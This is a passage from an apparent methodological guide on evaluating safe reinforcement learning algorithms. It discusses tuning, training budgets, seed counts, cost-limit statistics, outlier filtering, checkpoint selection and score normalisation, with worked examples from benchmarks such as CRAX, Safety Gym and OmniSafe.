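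1. The search ranges. Sauer prints them for every method. For PPO-Lagrangian, the actor's learning rate could vary from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the multiplier's from 0.0001 to 0.1. Authors should also check that the ranges were wide enough. Omi and colleagues did so by testing whether their best runs were unusually close to the edge of a range, and found almost no such effect.
2. The number of trials and their length. Sauer gave each method 96 hours per navigation task, after which no new trial could start. This sounds equal, but faster methods completed more trials. Each trial lasted up to 2.5 million steps, a quarter of the final training run, which saves computing time but may favour settings that learn quickly at first.
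3. The tasks used for tuning. Sauer tuned separately on every task, so the results show what each method can do with tuning by task. An author who wants to claim that one setting works everywhere should choose it on some tasks and test it on others.
4. The rule for choosing the winner, including what happens to settings that exceed the cost limit.
5. The seeds. Sauer tuned with seeds 100 to 102 and evaluated with seeds 200 to 204, so a setting that won through a lucky seed didn't carry the same luck into the results.
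6. The methods that received no tuning, and why. Sauer didn't tune two slower methods, SPICE and SPICE-CSC, because the search would have taken too long.
7. The total cost incurred during tuning, if the paper reports a cost rate or claims that the method learns safely.

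## Setting the training budget

The training budget is the number of environment steps allowed for training. A method that exceeds the cost limit after 1 million steps may meet it after 10 million, so the budget can determine whether a baseline looks safe.

Researchers can compare methods after equal amounts of experience or after each has converged, meaning that further training barely changes its scores. Performance after equal experience matters most when experience must be limited, as it must for a real robot that can do damage at every step. When the agent trains in a simulator and people use only the finished policy, performance at convergence matters most.

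Suppose method A has a return of 20 after 1 million steps and never improves, while method B has a return of 5 after 1 million steps and 25 after 10 million. An author who trains both for 1 million steps can say that A learns faster, but would be wrong to conclude that A is the better method in general.

Copying scores between papers can also confuse how fast a method learns with how well it eventually performs. Milosevic and colleagues printed what appears to be Ji and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian score after 10 million steps beside their own results after 1 million. A new method that matches the older score gives good evidence of fast learning, but if it falls short, readers can't tell whether it is worse or just had less training.

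The problem also occurs outside safe RL. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that the ranking of algorithms after long training doesn't reliably predict their ranking after short training. Researchers who design methods for small amounts of data often compare them with an algorithm that did best with large amounts, assuming it is also the strongest baseline when data is scarce. If it isn't, a new method can beat it and still be worse than other existing algorithms.

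CRAX's tuning sweeps show that the same training budget can be long enough for one task and too short for another. Tomilin and colleagues included the same default settings in both the 300-million-step and 500-million-step sweeps. The table lists return, then cost.

| Method | Point Goal, 300M | Point Goal, 500M | Reacher Reach, 300M | Reacher Reach, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 / 23.8 | 34.5 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 25.6 | 56.8 / 24.0 |
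| PID-Lagrangian | 34.0 / 23.9 | 34.6 / 25.1 | 48.8 / 25.4 | 67.9 / 24.2 |
| P3O | 34.3 / 24.7 | 34.5 / 25.2 | 28.9 / 32.2 | 31.4 / 25.4 |
| FOCOPS | 36.8 / 24.8 | 37.2 / 25.0 | 112.9 / 24.3 | 120.7 / 24.1 |

On Point Goal, no method's return changed by more than 0.6. On Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by half and P3O's cost fell from well above the limit to just above it. Some of this may be luck, since the three-seed scores from the sweeps on Reacher Reach differ widely from the ten-seed results.

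### Safety Gym's budgets

Many later baselines take their training length from Safety Gym. In 2019, Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car robots for 10 million steps, collecting 30,000 steps of experience for each policy update. Doggo had 100 million steps, with 60,000 per update. The number of updates is therefore

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000}{30{,}000} \approx 333 \quad\text{for Point and Car, and}\quad \frac{100{,}000{,}000}{60{,}000} \approx 1{,}667 \quad\text{for Doggo.}$$

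If a researcher keeps these settings but stops after 1 million steps, Point gets 33 updates and Doggo gets about 17. A baseline tuned for the full length may have barely begun to learn. If the multiplier also changes once per batch, it can be adjusted toward the right penalty only 33 times for Point. Smaller batches would allow more updates, but each update would use fewer episodes, so the researcher would need to retune the other settings too.

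Stopping training early can make a Lagrangian method look unsafe or useless, depending on its multiplier's initial value. If the multiplier starts near zero, the agent may not have learned to avoid costs yet. This could be why TRPO-Lagrangian's cost on PointGoal1 was much higher in Tetteh and Fleming's short runs than in Ji and colleagues' long ones. If the multiplier starts high, the agent may still be too cautious to earn much reward.

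### Baselines that did not converge

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared a shield with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. For each state, the shield calculates the lowest possible probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there, then allows only choices that keep the agent's risk within a set bound. The tasks included small grid worlds, a media streaming problem and a version of Pac-Man.

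The main runs lasted between 25,000 and 500,000 steps, or 12 to 244 batches of 2,048 steps each. The shielded agent learned every task safely. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to learn the safety constraint but earned much less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggested that these methods converge slowly when the safety requirement is very strict.

They then made the tasks easier by raising the maximum allowed probability of reaching an unsafe state from 0.05 to 0.5, and trained the baselines for longer, up to a million steps. Because computing power was limited, they averaged over 3 runs instead of the usual 10. Neither baseline converged on the two Bridge Crossing tasks or the harder Colour Bomb task. On the easier Colour Bomb task and Media Streaming, CPO reached the best policy, roughly within the looser bound, but PPO-Lagrangian still failed.

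CPO's success on two tasks suggests that it can do better than its poor scores in the main runs. But we can't tell how much of the improvement came from longer training, because the bound also changed.

The baselines' settings may also have slowed their learning. In the longer runs, they collected 20,000 steps per batch, so a million steps gave them only 50 batches. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 10, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues thought its slow adjustment probably caused the failure. Simsir and colleagues started theirs at 0.001. I read these results as strong evidence that the shielded agent learns faster than the baselines as configured, but very weak evidence about the baselines at convergence.

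### On-policy and off-policy methods

A limit on environment steps tends to favour off-policy methods, such as SAC, over on-policy methods, such as PPO. Off-policy methods store their experience and reuse it many times, while on-policy methods learn from experience that their current policy has just collected, then discard it.

Simsir and colleagues gave every method 3 million steps on the navigation tasks. Their settings for PointGoal1 show how differently the methods used those steps:

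| Method | Type | How it learns | Over 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | On-policy | From fresh batches of 20,000 steps | 150 batches |
| RESPO | On-policy | From fresh batches of 30,000 steps | 100 batches |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Off-policy | One update per four steps | About 750,000 updates |
| Simsir and colleagues' method | Off-policy | One update per four steps | About 750,000 updates |
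| ALGD | Off-policy | Ten updates per step | About 30 million updates |

PPO-Lagrangian goes over each batch up to 40 times, so the number of batches is not the number of updates. But on the navigation tasks its policy collects new experience only 150 times, compared with 500 on the locomotion tasks. Collecting 500 batches on the navigation tasks would have taken 10 million steps. The comparison is a fair test of learning from equal experience, but it can't show how good PPO-Lagrangian would eventually become.

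*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by omitting CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CUP, because on-policy methods have a reputation for high variance and slow convergence. This is better than including baselines that have hardly trained, but it limits the paper's claims to off-policy methods. *SGPC* (2026) includes CPO and CUP as additional comparisons. It also gives the off-policy baseline CVPO the same episode length, total steps and update frequency as the other methods, because the original CVPO experiments used different versions of the tasks.

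The advantage of reusing experience may disappear with a long enough training budget. Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with SAC-Lagrangian on four CRAX tasks, giving each 500 million steps, and neither was better overall. SAC-Lagrangian, which reused each step 16 times on average, met the limit on all four tasks and had a much higher return on Humanoid Height (4,988 against 2,719). PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return on Point Goal and Ant Velocity.

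### Longer runs and the cost rate

The budget changes the cost rate even if the agent behaves in exactly the same way. Suppose an agent incurs a cost of 0.1 per step for its first million steps and 0.01 per step after that. After $n$ steps, where $n$ is at least 1 million, its cost rate is

$$\rho(n) = \frac{100{,}000 + 0.01\,(n - 1{,}000{,}000)}{n}$$

| Training steps | Total cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|
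| 2 million | 110,000 | 0.055 |
| 6 million | 150,000 | 0.025 |
| 10 million | 190,000 | 0.019 |

The agent fails to meet the usual ceiling of 0.025 after 2 million training steps, just meets it after 6 million and meets it comfortably after 10 million. Two papers with different training budgets could therefore report different conclusions about whether the same agent learned safely.

Total cost has the opposite bias. It grows as long as training continues, so longer runs look worse even when the later behaviour is safe. It helps to also report the cost the agent incurred before it settled within the limit, which in this example is 100,000 however long the run continues.

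### Violations during training in CRAX

CRAX's main results describe policies after 500 million steps. In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues used the same runs to measure how four methods performed during training. Reward efficiency is the average return over training, divided by the best final return of any constrained method on the task. A method scores close to 1 if it reaches a good policy early.

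Their safety measure is cumulative violation:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T \max\big(C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ steps, $d$ is the cost limit and $T$ is the length of training. The score is 0 if the average cost never exceeded the limit, and 1 if the excess, averaged over training, equaled the limit.

P3O learned fastest, with a mean reward efficiency of 0.59 on the level 1 tasks, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PID-Lagrangian. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, P3O finished with a cost of 19.3, below the limit of 25, but its cumulative violation was above 1, meaning that it exceeded the limit by an average of more than 25 per episode. Episodes on this task last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes and more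 than 6 million units of cost above the limit. The table of final scores does not include this excess.

FOCOPS was the only one of the four that stayed within the limit throughout training on Humanoid Velocity. It also barely learned the task, with a final return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

PID-Lagrangian had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the limit, as its designers intended.

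Cumulative violation has the same weakness as the cost rate, because it also divides by the length of training. The agent in the worked example has an episode cost of 100 for its first million steps and 10 after that. Its cumulative violation would be 1.5 after 2 million steps, 0.3 after 10 million and 0.006 after 500 million.

### Budgets other than environment steps

Equal environment steps can still leave methods with very different amounts of computing, data or prior knowledge.

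**Wall-clock time.** On Reacher Reach, Tomilin and colleagues needed 13 minutes to train PPO for 500 million steps and 41 minutes to train SAC. If both had stopped after 13 minutes, SAC would have trained for only about 160 million steps. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a suite of operations research problems, similarly reports that the off-policy method DDPG-Lagrangian took about twice as long as the on-policy methods. The gap was much larger in Simsir and colleagues' timing test, where ALGD took 139.8 milliseconds per environment step and their own method took 4.1. At those speeds, a run of 3 million steps takes nearly five days for ALGD and about three and a half hours for their method.

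Setting the training budget in time instead of environment steps can reverse a ranking of methods. In ordinary RL, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) reports that SAC and TD-MPC2 generally need fewer environment steps than PPO to perform well. But PPO can reach that performance in less time because it collects experience from a very large number of simulations in parallel. Time is a reasonable budget for a researcher with a simulator, but it measures harm poorly because a faster method may simply produce its violations in less time.

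**Simulated steps inside a learned model.** Methods such as SafeDreamer learn a model of the environment and also train on steps simulated in it. Ray and colleagues considered this approach promising for safety, because an agent that neither stores experience nor learns a model has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Simulated violations hurt nobody, so authors are right to leave them out of the cost rate. They still need to report the number of simulated steps, which can far exceed the number of real ones and take a lot of computing.

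**Offline data.** *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model from recorded data before it starts acting, then stays safe in every training episode. This result is useful to anyone who already has such recordings, but it relies on experience gathered before training. Authors should state how much data they used, how many safety violations occurred while collecting it, and whether the baselines had it too.

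The shield in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' paper requires advance information about which states are unsafe and how likely each action is to lead towards them. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO had to learn this by trial and error, so the shielded agent had a large advantage from the start, even with the same number of training steps.

In *SafeExplorer* (2026), each method can use the same recovery policy, a separate agent that was trained earlier, no longer learns, and takes over near danger. Because the two recovery-based baselines also use it, its earlier training doesn't favour the new method over them. In a transfer experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained an agent with plain PPO for half of the step budget, then switched to a safe method for the other half. Because both halves count towards the budget, the comparison with direct training is fair.

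### Reporting more than one budget

Authors can avoid most of these problems by showing results over the whole of training:

1. Plot return, episode cost and cost rate against environment steps for every method. Ray and colleagues did this for all 18 Safety Gym tasks.
2. Give scores at a short budget and a long one, and say which question each answers.
3. Report total violations as well as the rate, along with the number of steps.
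4. State any other data, knowledge or computing that one method had and another lacked.

*VRL3* (2022), which isn't about safety, shows why both budgets matter. Its method needs far less data than RRL to reach a 90 per cent success rate, with an average improvement of 780 per cent. An appendix compares the two methods after longer training, where the difference is much smaller. A reader who saw only the 780 per cent figure might expect the final policies to differ just as much.

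Researchers should choose the long budget by looking at the learning curves rather than by following convention. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on closely matched versions of the Ant Velocity task in CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium. Its return levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium, probably because the physics and the PPO code differ. A budget of 1 million steps would have been about right in CRAX but far too short in Safety-Gymnasium.

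Authors also can't always get the short-budget score from partway through a long run. Some methods, including RESPO in Simsir and colleagues' comparison, lower their learning rate steadily during training. One million steps into a 10-million-step run, the learning rate is still high, whereas a run planned for 1 million steps would have finished lowering it. A fair short-budget test of these methods requires separate training runs.

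## Choosing the number of seeds and evaluation episodes

Two training runs with the same method, settings and training budget can produce one safe policy and one unsafe one. The seed determines the network's starting weights, the layouts the agent meets and its random exploration, and small early differences can grow as the agent learns. A trained policy's cost also varies between episodes, for example because some layouts put more hazards in the agent's way.

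A reported cost therefore contains two kinds of random error. Training more policies reduces both, while testing each policy for more episodes reduces only the second. Suppose researchers train $k$ policies and test each for $m$ episodes. Write $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ for the standard deviation of average cost between policies, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ for the standard deviation of cost between episodes of one policy. The standard error of the reported mean, which is its typical distance from the method's true average cost, is

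$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{k\,m}}$$

For example, let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be 20 and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ be 40:

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 5.3 |

With five runs, evaluating a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the error. Doubling the number of runs reduces it more, even with only ten episodes per run.

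*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* trained CPO on a lane-keeping task with ten seeds and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. Of the 10,000 episodes, 64.2 per cent had no violation. If all the episodes were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 63.3 to 65.1 per cent. But the paper's interval, calculated from the ten seeds around an interquartile mean of 73.7 per cent, runs from 32.5 to 99.6 per cent. At least one policy had no safe episodes. A thousand episodes are enough to estimate a single policy's safety rate to within about 3 percentage points, so nearly all of this uncertainty comes from differences between training runs.

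Some papers clearly label the two kinds of error. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies agents that carry out tasks in a computer terminal, repeats the whole evaluation three times. It explains that the resulting standard deviation applies to one fixed policy, and that measuring variation between trained policies would take separate training runs.

### What a ± includes

Many results tables have a ± after each cost but no explanation of which kind of variation it covers. A reader can sometimes work it out, because costs are never negative and the standard deviation of $n$ non-negative numbers can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$ times their mean. With five seeds, a ± above 2.24 times the mean cost can't be the standard deviation of the seeds' averages.

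OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the library's official results page, gives a script with five seeds. It lists a cost of 12.36 ± 43.39 for a version of Simmer on PointGoal2. The ± figure is 3.5 times the mean, which is possible only with at least 13 values. It must therefore include variation between episodes, and the page doesn't show how much comes from differences between seeds.

On CarGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 21.72 ± 32.06 and TRPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 26.80 ± 5.64. Only PPO-Lagrangian's mean is within the limit of 25, but its cost varies much more. If its figures came from 50 independent episodes, the 95 per cent interval for its mean would run from about 13 to 31. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because episodes from the same run tend to resemble each other. Eleven entries in the table have a mean cost below 25 and a standard deviation above 25.

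### The CRAX seed study

Researchers often use three or five seeds because training is slow. Tomilin and colleagues measured a top speed of about 20,000 steps per second for Safety-Gymnasium, and at that speed simulating 500 million steps takes about seven hours. CRAX is fast enough that they could train eight methods with 20 seeds on all eight level 1 tasks, a total of 1,280 runs.

They used these runs to study how precision improves with more seeds. For each number of seeds, they divided the half-width of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the final score by the mean over seeds. For instance, if the mean is 20 and this ratio is 40 per cent, the interval runs from 12 to 28. Each reported figure is the average of this ratio over both reward and cost and over all eight methods.

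| Seeds | Half-width, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90 per cent |
| 3 | 40 per cent |
| 5 | 22 per cent |

With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30 per cent on the hardest tasks. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to agents that occasionally fail to learn a useful policy.

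The figures mix reward and cost, so we can't use them to work out how many seeds an author needs to measure cost alone. Lagrangian methods steer every run towards the same cost limit, so their costs may vary less between seeds than their returns do. The percentages also become very large when a mean is close to zero, which may partly explain why the half-width on Spider Lift was 382 per cent with two seeds.

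Tomilin and colleagues concluded that the gains beyond five seeds are small on most tasks, and used ten for their main results. Whether five seeds are enough for a safety claim depends on how close the cost is to the limit. If a method's mean cost is 23 and the interval's half-width is 22 per cent of the mean, the interval runs from 18 to 28, so we can't tell whether the method meets a limit of 25. The interval would exclude 25 only if the half-width were below about 9 per cent.

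Using few seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Similar results are likely whenever a method fails only occasionally. If one run in five fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 51 per cent with three seeds, 33 per cent with five, 11 per cent with ten and 1 per cent with 20.

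### One bad run in five

Suppose that five runs end with average costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 95. Their mean is

$$\frac{4 \times 5 + 95}{5} = 23$$

A results table would show that the method meets a limit of 25, even though the fifth policy's cost is almost four times that. Someone who trains a single policy with this method might get one like the fifth, and five runs are too few to estimate precisely how likely that is. Four of the five policies met the limit, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 28 to 99 per cent for the true success rate.

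The usual confidence interval for the mean is 23 ± 50. It describes these results badly because its lower end is negative, which is impossible for a cost, but readers can at least see from its upper end of 73 that the method may be unsafe. The median and interquartile mean are both 5, so reporting either would make the method look even safer than the mean does. Authors can avoid the problem by printing the cost of every run. If there isn't room, they can give the number of runs within the limit and the cost of the worst run.

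When training takes place in a simulator, a developer could reasonably argue that nobody would deploy the fifth policy, because a short test would expose it. The paper should then make clear that its claim is about the whole procedure of training several policies, testing them and discarding the bad ones. If the agents learn in the real world, the harm done in the discarded run has already happened.

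### Zero violations

An author who sees no violations in 50 test episodes may be tempted to call the policy safe. If the true violation rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

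The upper bound is therefore about 6 per cent after 50 clean episodes, 1 per cent after 300 and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

Medical researchers use the same rule of three when a drug trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. In safe RL, the corresponding questions are which events have a cost and how long the episodes last.

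The bound is higher if the 50 episodes come from only a few training runs, because episodes of the same policy aren't independent evidence about the method. A common approximation replaces $n$ with an effective number of episodes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k\,m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between violations in episodes from the same run. With five runs of ten episodes each, the results are:

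| Correlation ρ | Effective episodes | Upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 6 per cent |
| 0.2 | 18 | 15 per cent |
| 1 | 5 | 45 per cent |

In the last row, every policy is either always safe or always unsafe, so there are effectively only five observations. Authors can rarely estimate ρ from results with no violations, so they should report the number of runs and the number of episodes separately.

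A short test can miss rare violations. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports that SAC with a large fixed penalty for each violation, one of its baselines, was safe in 99.9 per cent of 10,000 episodes on the drone task. At a rate of one unsafe episode in 1,000, a test of 50 episodes will show no violations 95 per cent of the time.

On the lane-keeping task, the same baseline and the paper's new method both had no violations in 10,000 episodes. The evidence is stronger for the new method, because it corrects every action in a way that provably keeps the vehicle safe if its model of the vehicle is right. Its clean test therefore mainly checks the model and the code. The baseline has no such proof, and its ten clean runs give an upper bound of 26 per cent on the chance that a new training run would produce an unsafe policy.

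### Removing outliers

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, another page of the library's documentation, compares methods using plots of rewards and costs over 10 million training steps. The captions say that the data covers five random seeds and leaves out points more than three standard deviations away. A reader might worry that the developers dropped whole training runs, but the arithmetic rules this out. Among $n$ values, the furthest that any one can lie from the mean is

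$$\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

sample standard deviations. For five values, this is 1.79. In the example with costs of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 95, the bad run lies exactly 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, and it would still do so if its cost were 9,500. A filter at three standard deviations can't remove anything from a set of fewer than 11 values.

Each point is an individual training episode, since the captions describe the plots as distributions of all episodic rewards and costs. With 1,000-step episodes, five seeds provide about 50,000 points per method and task, so the filter can remove many of them.

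This kind of filter is risky for a safety measure because it mostly removes the worst episodes. Costs can't fall below zero, and zero is often less than three standard deviations below the mean, in which case only high costs can be outliers. Suppose 95 episodes have a cost of 10 and five have a cost of 400:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 95 |
| Mean cost | 29.5 | 10 |
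| Highest cost | 400 | 10 |

The method exceeds a limit of 25 before the filter is applied and easily meets it afterwards. At most a tenth of the points can lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the filter removes only rare, severe harm. For many uses, preventing such harm is the main reason to want a safe method.

OmniSafe's developers also use these plots to compare the methods' largest violations, the points the filter is most likely to remove. They conclude that PPO-Lagrangian has larger extremes than PID-Lagrangian. That may well be true, but the plots can't show how large the extremes were. The captions describe the filter only for these plots, and nothing on the results page suggests that the developers also filtered its tables.

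As with tasks, authors may leave out a point for a reason unrelated to its score, such as a simulator error, but they should report the result with and without it. If a few extreme costs make a plot hard to read, they can cut off the axis and state how many points lie beyond it.

### Rankings and limits

In the position paper *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that most researchers can't run enough seeds to rank methods reliably. They ran eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times each on each of 14 small, classic problems and treated the results as the truth. They then simulated experiments with 10 to 1,000 seeds by sampling from these results, and checked how often the 95 per cent confidence intervals were right.

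Jordan and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the results to estimate uncertainty. The intervals became reliable only at between 10 and 100 seeds, depending on how the tasks were weighted, and they advise against trusting intervals from fewer than 100. Even at 100 seeds, the intervals were 0.15 to 0.18 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds, because the leading algorithms performed similarly and none won on every problem. It took fewer seeds when the algorithms' performance differed more.

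As an alternative, Jordan and colleagues propose more scientific testing, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In their survey of 144 non-theoretical RL papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference, 91 per cent included benchmark comparisons and 35 per cent included such experiments. One of their own experiments tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's decisions everywhere in a small grid world or only in places it often visits. Methods that restart the agent in rarely visited places improved its decisions over a larger area.

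Some safe RL experiments already show which part of a method makes it safe, which a ranking of methods can't do. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of safe episodes fell from 100 per cent to zero when the part of its method that corrects unsafe actions was removed from a trained drone policy. When that part was added only after training, every episode was safe, but the drone followed its path 41 to 45 per cent less accurately. The effect on safety is so large that hundreds of seeds aren't needed to detect it.

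The case against small benchmarks is weaker when researchers claim only that a method meets a cost limit. They then compare one uncertain average with a fixed number, so they don't need to combine results across tasks or distinguish methods that perform similarly. Jordan and colleagues themselves accept less rigorous benchmarks as a check on ideas that other experiments support, because the claims are weaker.

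The number of seeds still depends on the margin. Suppose that average cost has a standard deviation of 3 between runs, and that the authors want a one-sided 95 per cent bound:

- If the mean cost is 15, five runs give an upper bound of 17.9, which is well within a limit of 25.
- If the mean cost is 24, they need 27 runs to bring the upper bound below 25.
- To show that one method's cost is lower than another's when their means differ by 1, they need about 50 runs of each method.

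Lagrangian methods push cost toward the limit, which makes it hard to show that they stay below it. In CRAX's tuning sweeps, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Point Push was usually very close to the limit of 25. If a method's true average cost is exactly 25, no number of seeds can show that it is lower. Researchers who want to make a firm claim can train the agent with a limit of 20 and test it against 25.

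A bound on the mean also doesn't show that almost every training run will produce a safe policy. For that claim, authors have to count runs:

| Runs, all within the limit | Upper bound on the share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45 per cent |
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 29 | 10 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |

Five seeds can be enough to show that a method's average cost is well below the limit, but not that the method is reliable. Researchers should choose the number of seeds in advance. If they keep adding runs until the average falls below the limit, they are more likely to stop when it is low by chance.

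### Choosing a checkpoint

Authors have to decide which checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved during training, to report, and the last isn't always the best. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on standard robot control tasks without safety limits. It found that the final policy, or the best of the periodically tested policies, can differ considerably from the best policy the agent had during training.

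Picking the checkpoint with the best test score favours lucky results, just as picking the best of many tuning trials does. Suppose an author saves 20 checkpoints, each with a true violation rate of 10 per cent, and tests each for ten episodes. Any one of them has a 35 per cent chance of showing no violations:

$$0.9^{10} = 0.35$$

The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.35)^{20} > 0.999$$

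Although every checkpoint violates the constraint in one episode out of ten, the author is almost certain to find one that looks perfectly safe.

*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated humanoid robots, tested about 20 checkpoints per run for 100 episodes each. The best checkpoint's success rate was 5.5 to 13.6 percentage points higher than the average of the last five, depending on the method. Luck explains only part of the difference, because some policies did get worse. On one task, a method's runs peaked at 97.0 per cent on average and ended at 27.2 per cent.

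Choosing a checkpoint with one set of episodes and measuring it with another prevents a lucky score during selection from affecting the reported results. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* did this for all eight methods, using ten episodes to choose a checkpoint for each of the ten seeds and then testing the chosen policy for 1,000 episodes. Ten episodes are still too few to find the safest checkpoint reliably.

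*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026), a study of robot control, narrowed 181 checkpoints to six and tested those in 100 scenarios per task. The researchers used the scores from these tests to choose the final checkpoint, then reported the same scores as its results. They state that their confidence intervals don't correct for this selection, so readers know the scores may be too high.

Evaluating the selected checkpoint on separate episodes removes the lucky scores, but selection can still hide an unstable method. When a Lagrangian method's cost swings above and below the limit during training, developers can usually select a checkpoint from one of the low points. Reporting only that checkpoint is acceptable if they train in a simulator and deploy only the chosen policy. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, its policy will keep changing, so the high points matter too.

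Authors who can't run separate episodes can decide before training which checkpoints to report. *BiGym 2.0* uses the average of the last five checkpoints for this reason. When a method's cost oscillates, this average is steadier than the final checkpoint's score. But it describes five policies, and a user will deploy only one, whose cost could be well above the average.

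## Choosing the reference for normalised scores

Authors often want to average a method's results over several tasks, but returns and costs differ in scale from task to task. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 2,719 on Humanoid Height and about 34 on Point Goal. Doubling the Point Goal return would raise its average over the two tasks by only about 1 per cent. In Ji and colleagues' results, plain PPO's cost ranged from 33 on DoggoPush1 to 960 on the Humanoid speed-limit task.

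Authors normalise a score by dividing it by a reference value for the same task, or by rescaling it between two such values. On a single task, dividing every method's return by the same positive number can't change how the methods rank. The choice of reference matters when authors average over tasks, because a task with a small reference gets a large weight. It also matters when they claim, for example, that a method keeps 90 per cent of PPO's return.

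Four conventions are common in safe RL, and they can give the same policy very different safety scores. On PointGoal1, FOCOPS had a cost of 32.95 and PPO had 48.20. With a limit of 25, FOCOPS would score as follows:

| Convention | Calculation | Score | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | (32.95 − 25) ÷ (48.20 − 25) | 0.34 | A third of PPO's excess |
| GUARD | 32.95 ÷ 48.20 | 0.68 | A third less cost than PPO |
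| Safety-Gymnasium | 32.95 ÷ 25 | 1.32 | Over the limit |
| DSRL | Mean of 32.95 ÷ 20, ÷ 40 and ÷ 80 | 0.96 | Safe |

Two of these are approximations, because GUARD uses TRPO, not PPO, as its reference, and most methods tested on DSRL train a separate policy for each of its three limits.

### Safety Gym: excess relative to PPO

In 2019, Ray and colleagues took the final results of unconstrained PPO as the reference for each task. Their normalised return, cost rate and violation are

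$$\bar J_r = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \bar M_c = \frac{\max(0,\; J_c - d)}{\max(0.000001,\; J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d)}$$

The violation is 0 for any cost within the limit, so readers can't see how close a method came to exceeding it. A method with a cost of 24.9 gets a perfect score, although it could easily exceed the limit with new seeds.

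Ray and colleagues calculate the violation for each training run before averaging, so a safe run can't cancel out an unsafe one. In this respect the measure is stricter than mean cost. If the limit is 25, three runs with costs of 15, 25 and 35 have a mean cost that meets it, but their average excess is 3.3.

The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it can produce absurd scores. If PPO has a cost of 24 and another method has 26, with $d = 25$, the method's violation is

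$$\frac{\max(0,\; 26-25)}{\max(0.000001,\; 24-25)} = \frac{1}{0.000001} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

This didn't happen in Safety Gym, where PPO exceeded the limit on every constrained task. It could happen in CRAX, where PPO stays within the limit on two of the level 1 tasks.

Anyone would notice a score of a million. It is harder to notice the distortion when PPO exceeds the limit by only a little. Applying the same formula to Ji and colleagues' results gives:

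| Method and task | PPO's excess | Method's excess | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS, DoggoPush1 | 7.75 | 60 | 7.74 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Humanoid speed limit | 935.5 | 34.5 | 0.04 |

FOCOPS exceeded the limit by less than twice as much as TRPO-Lagrangian did, but its score is about 200 times as high. The Humanoid result would barely affect an average over both tasks.

### GUARD: cost relative to TRPO

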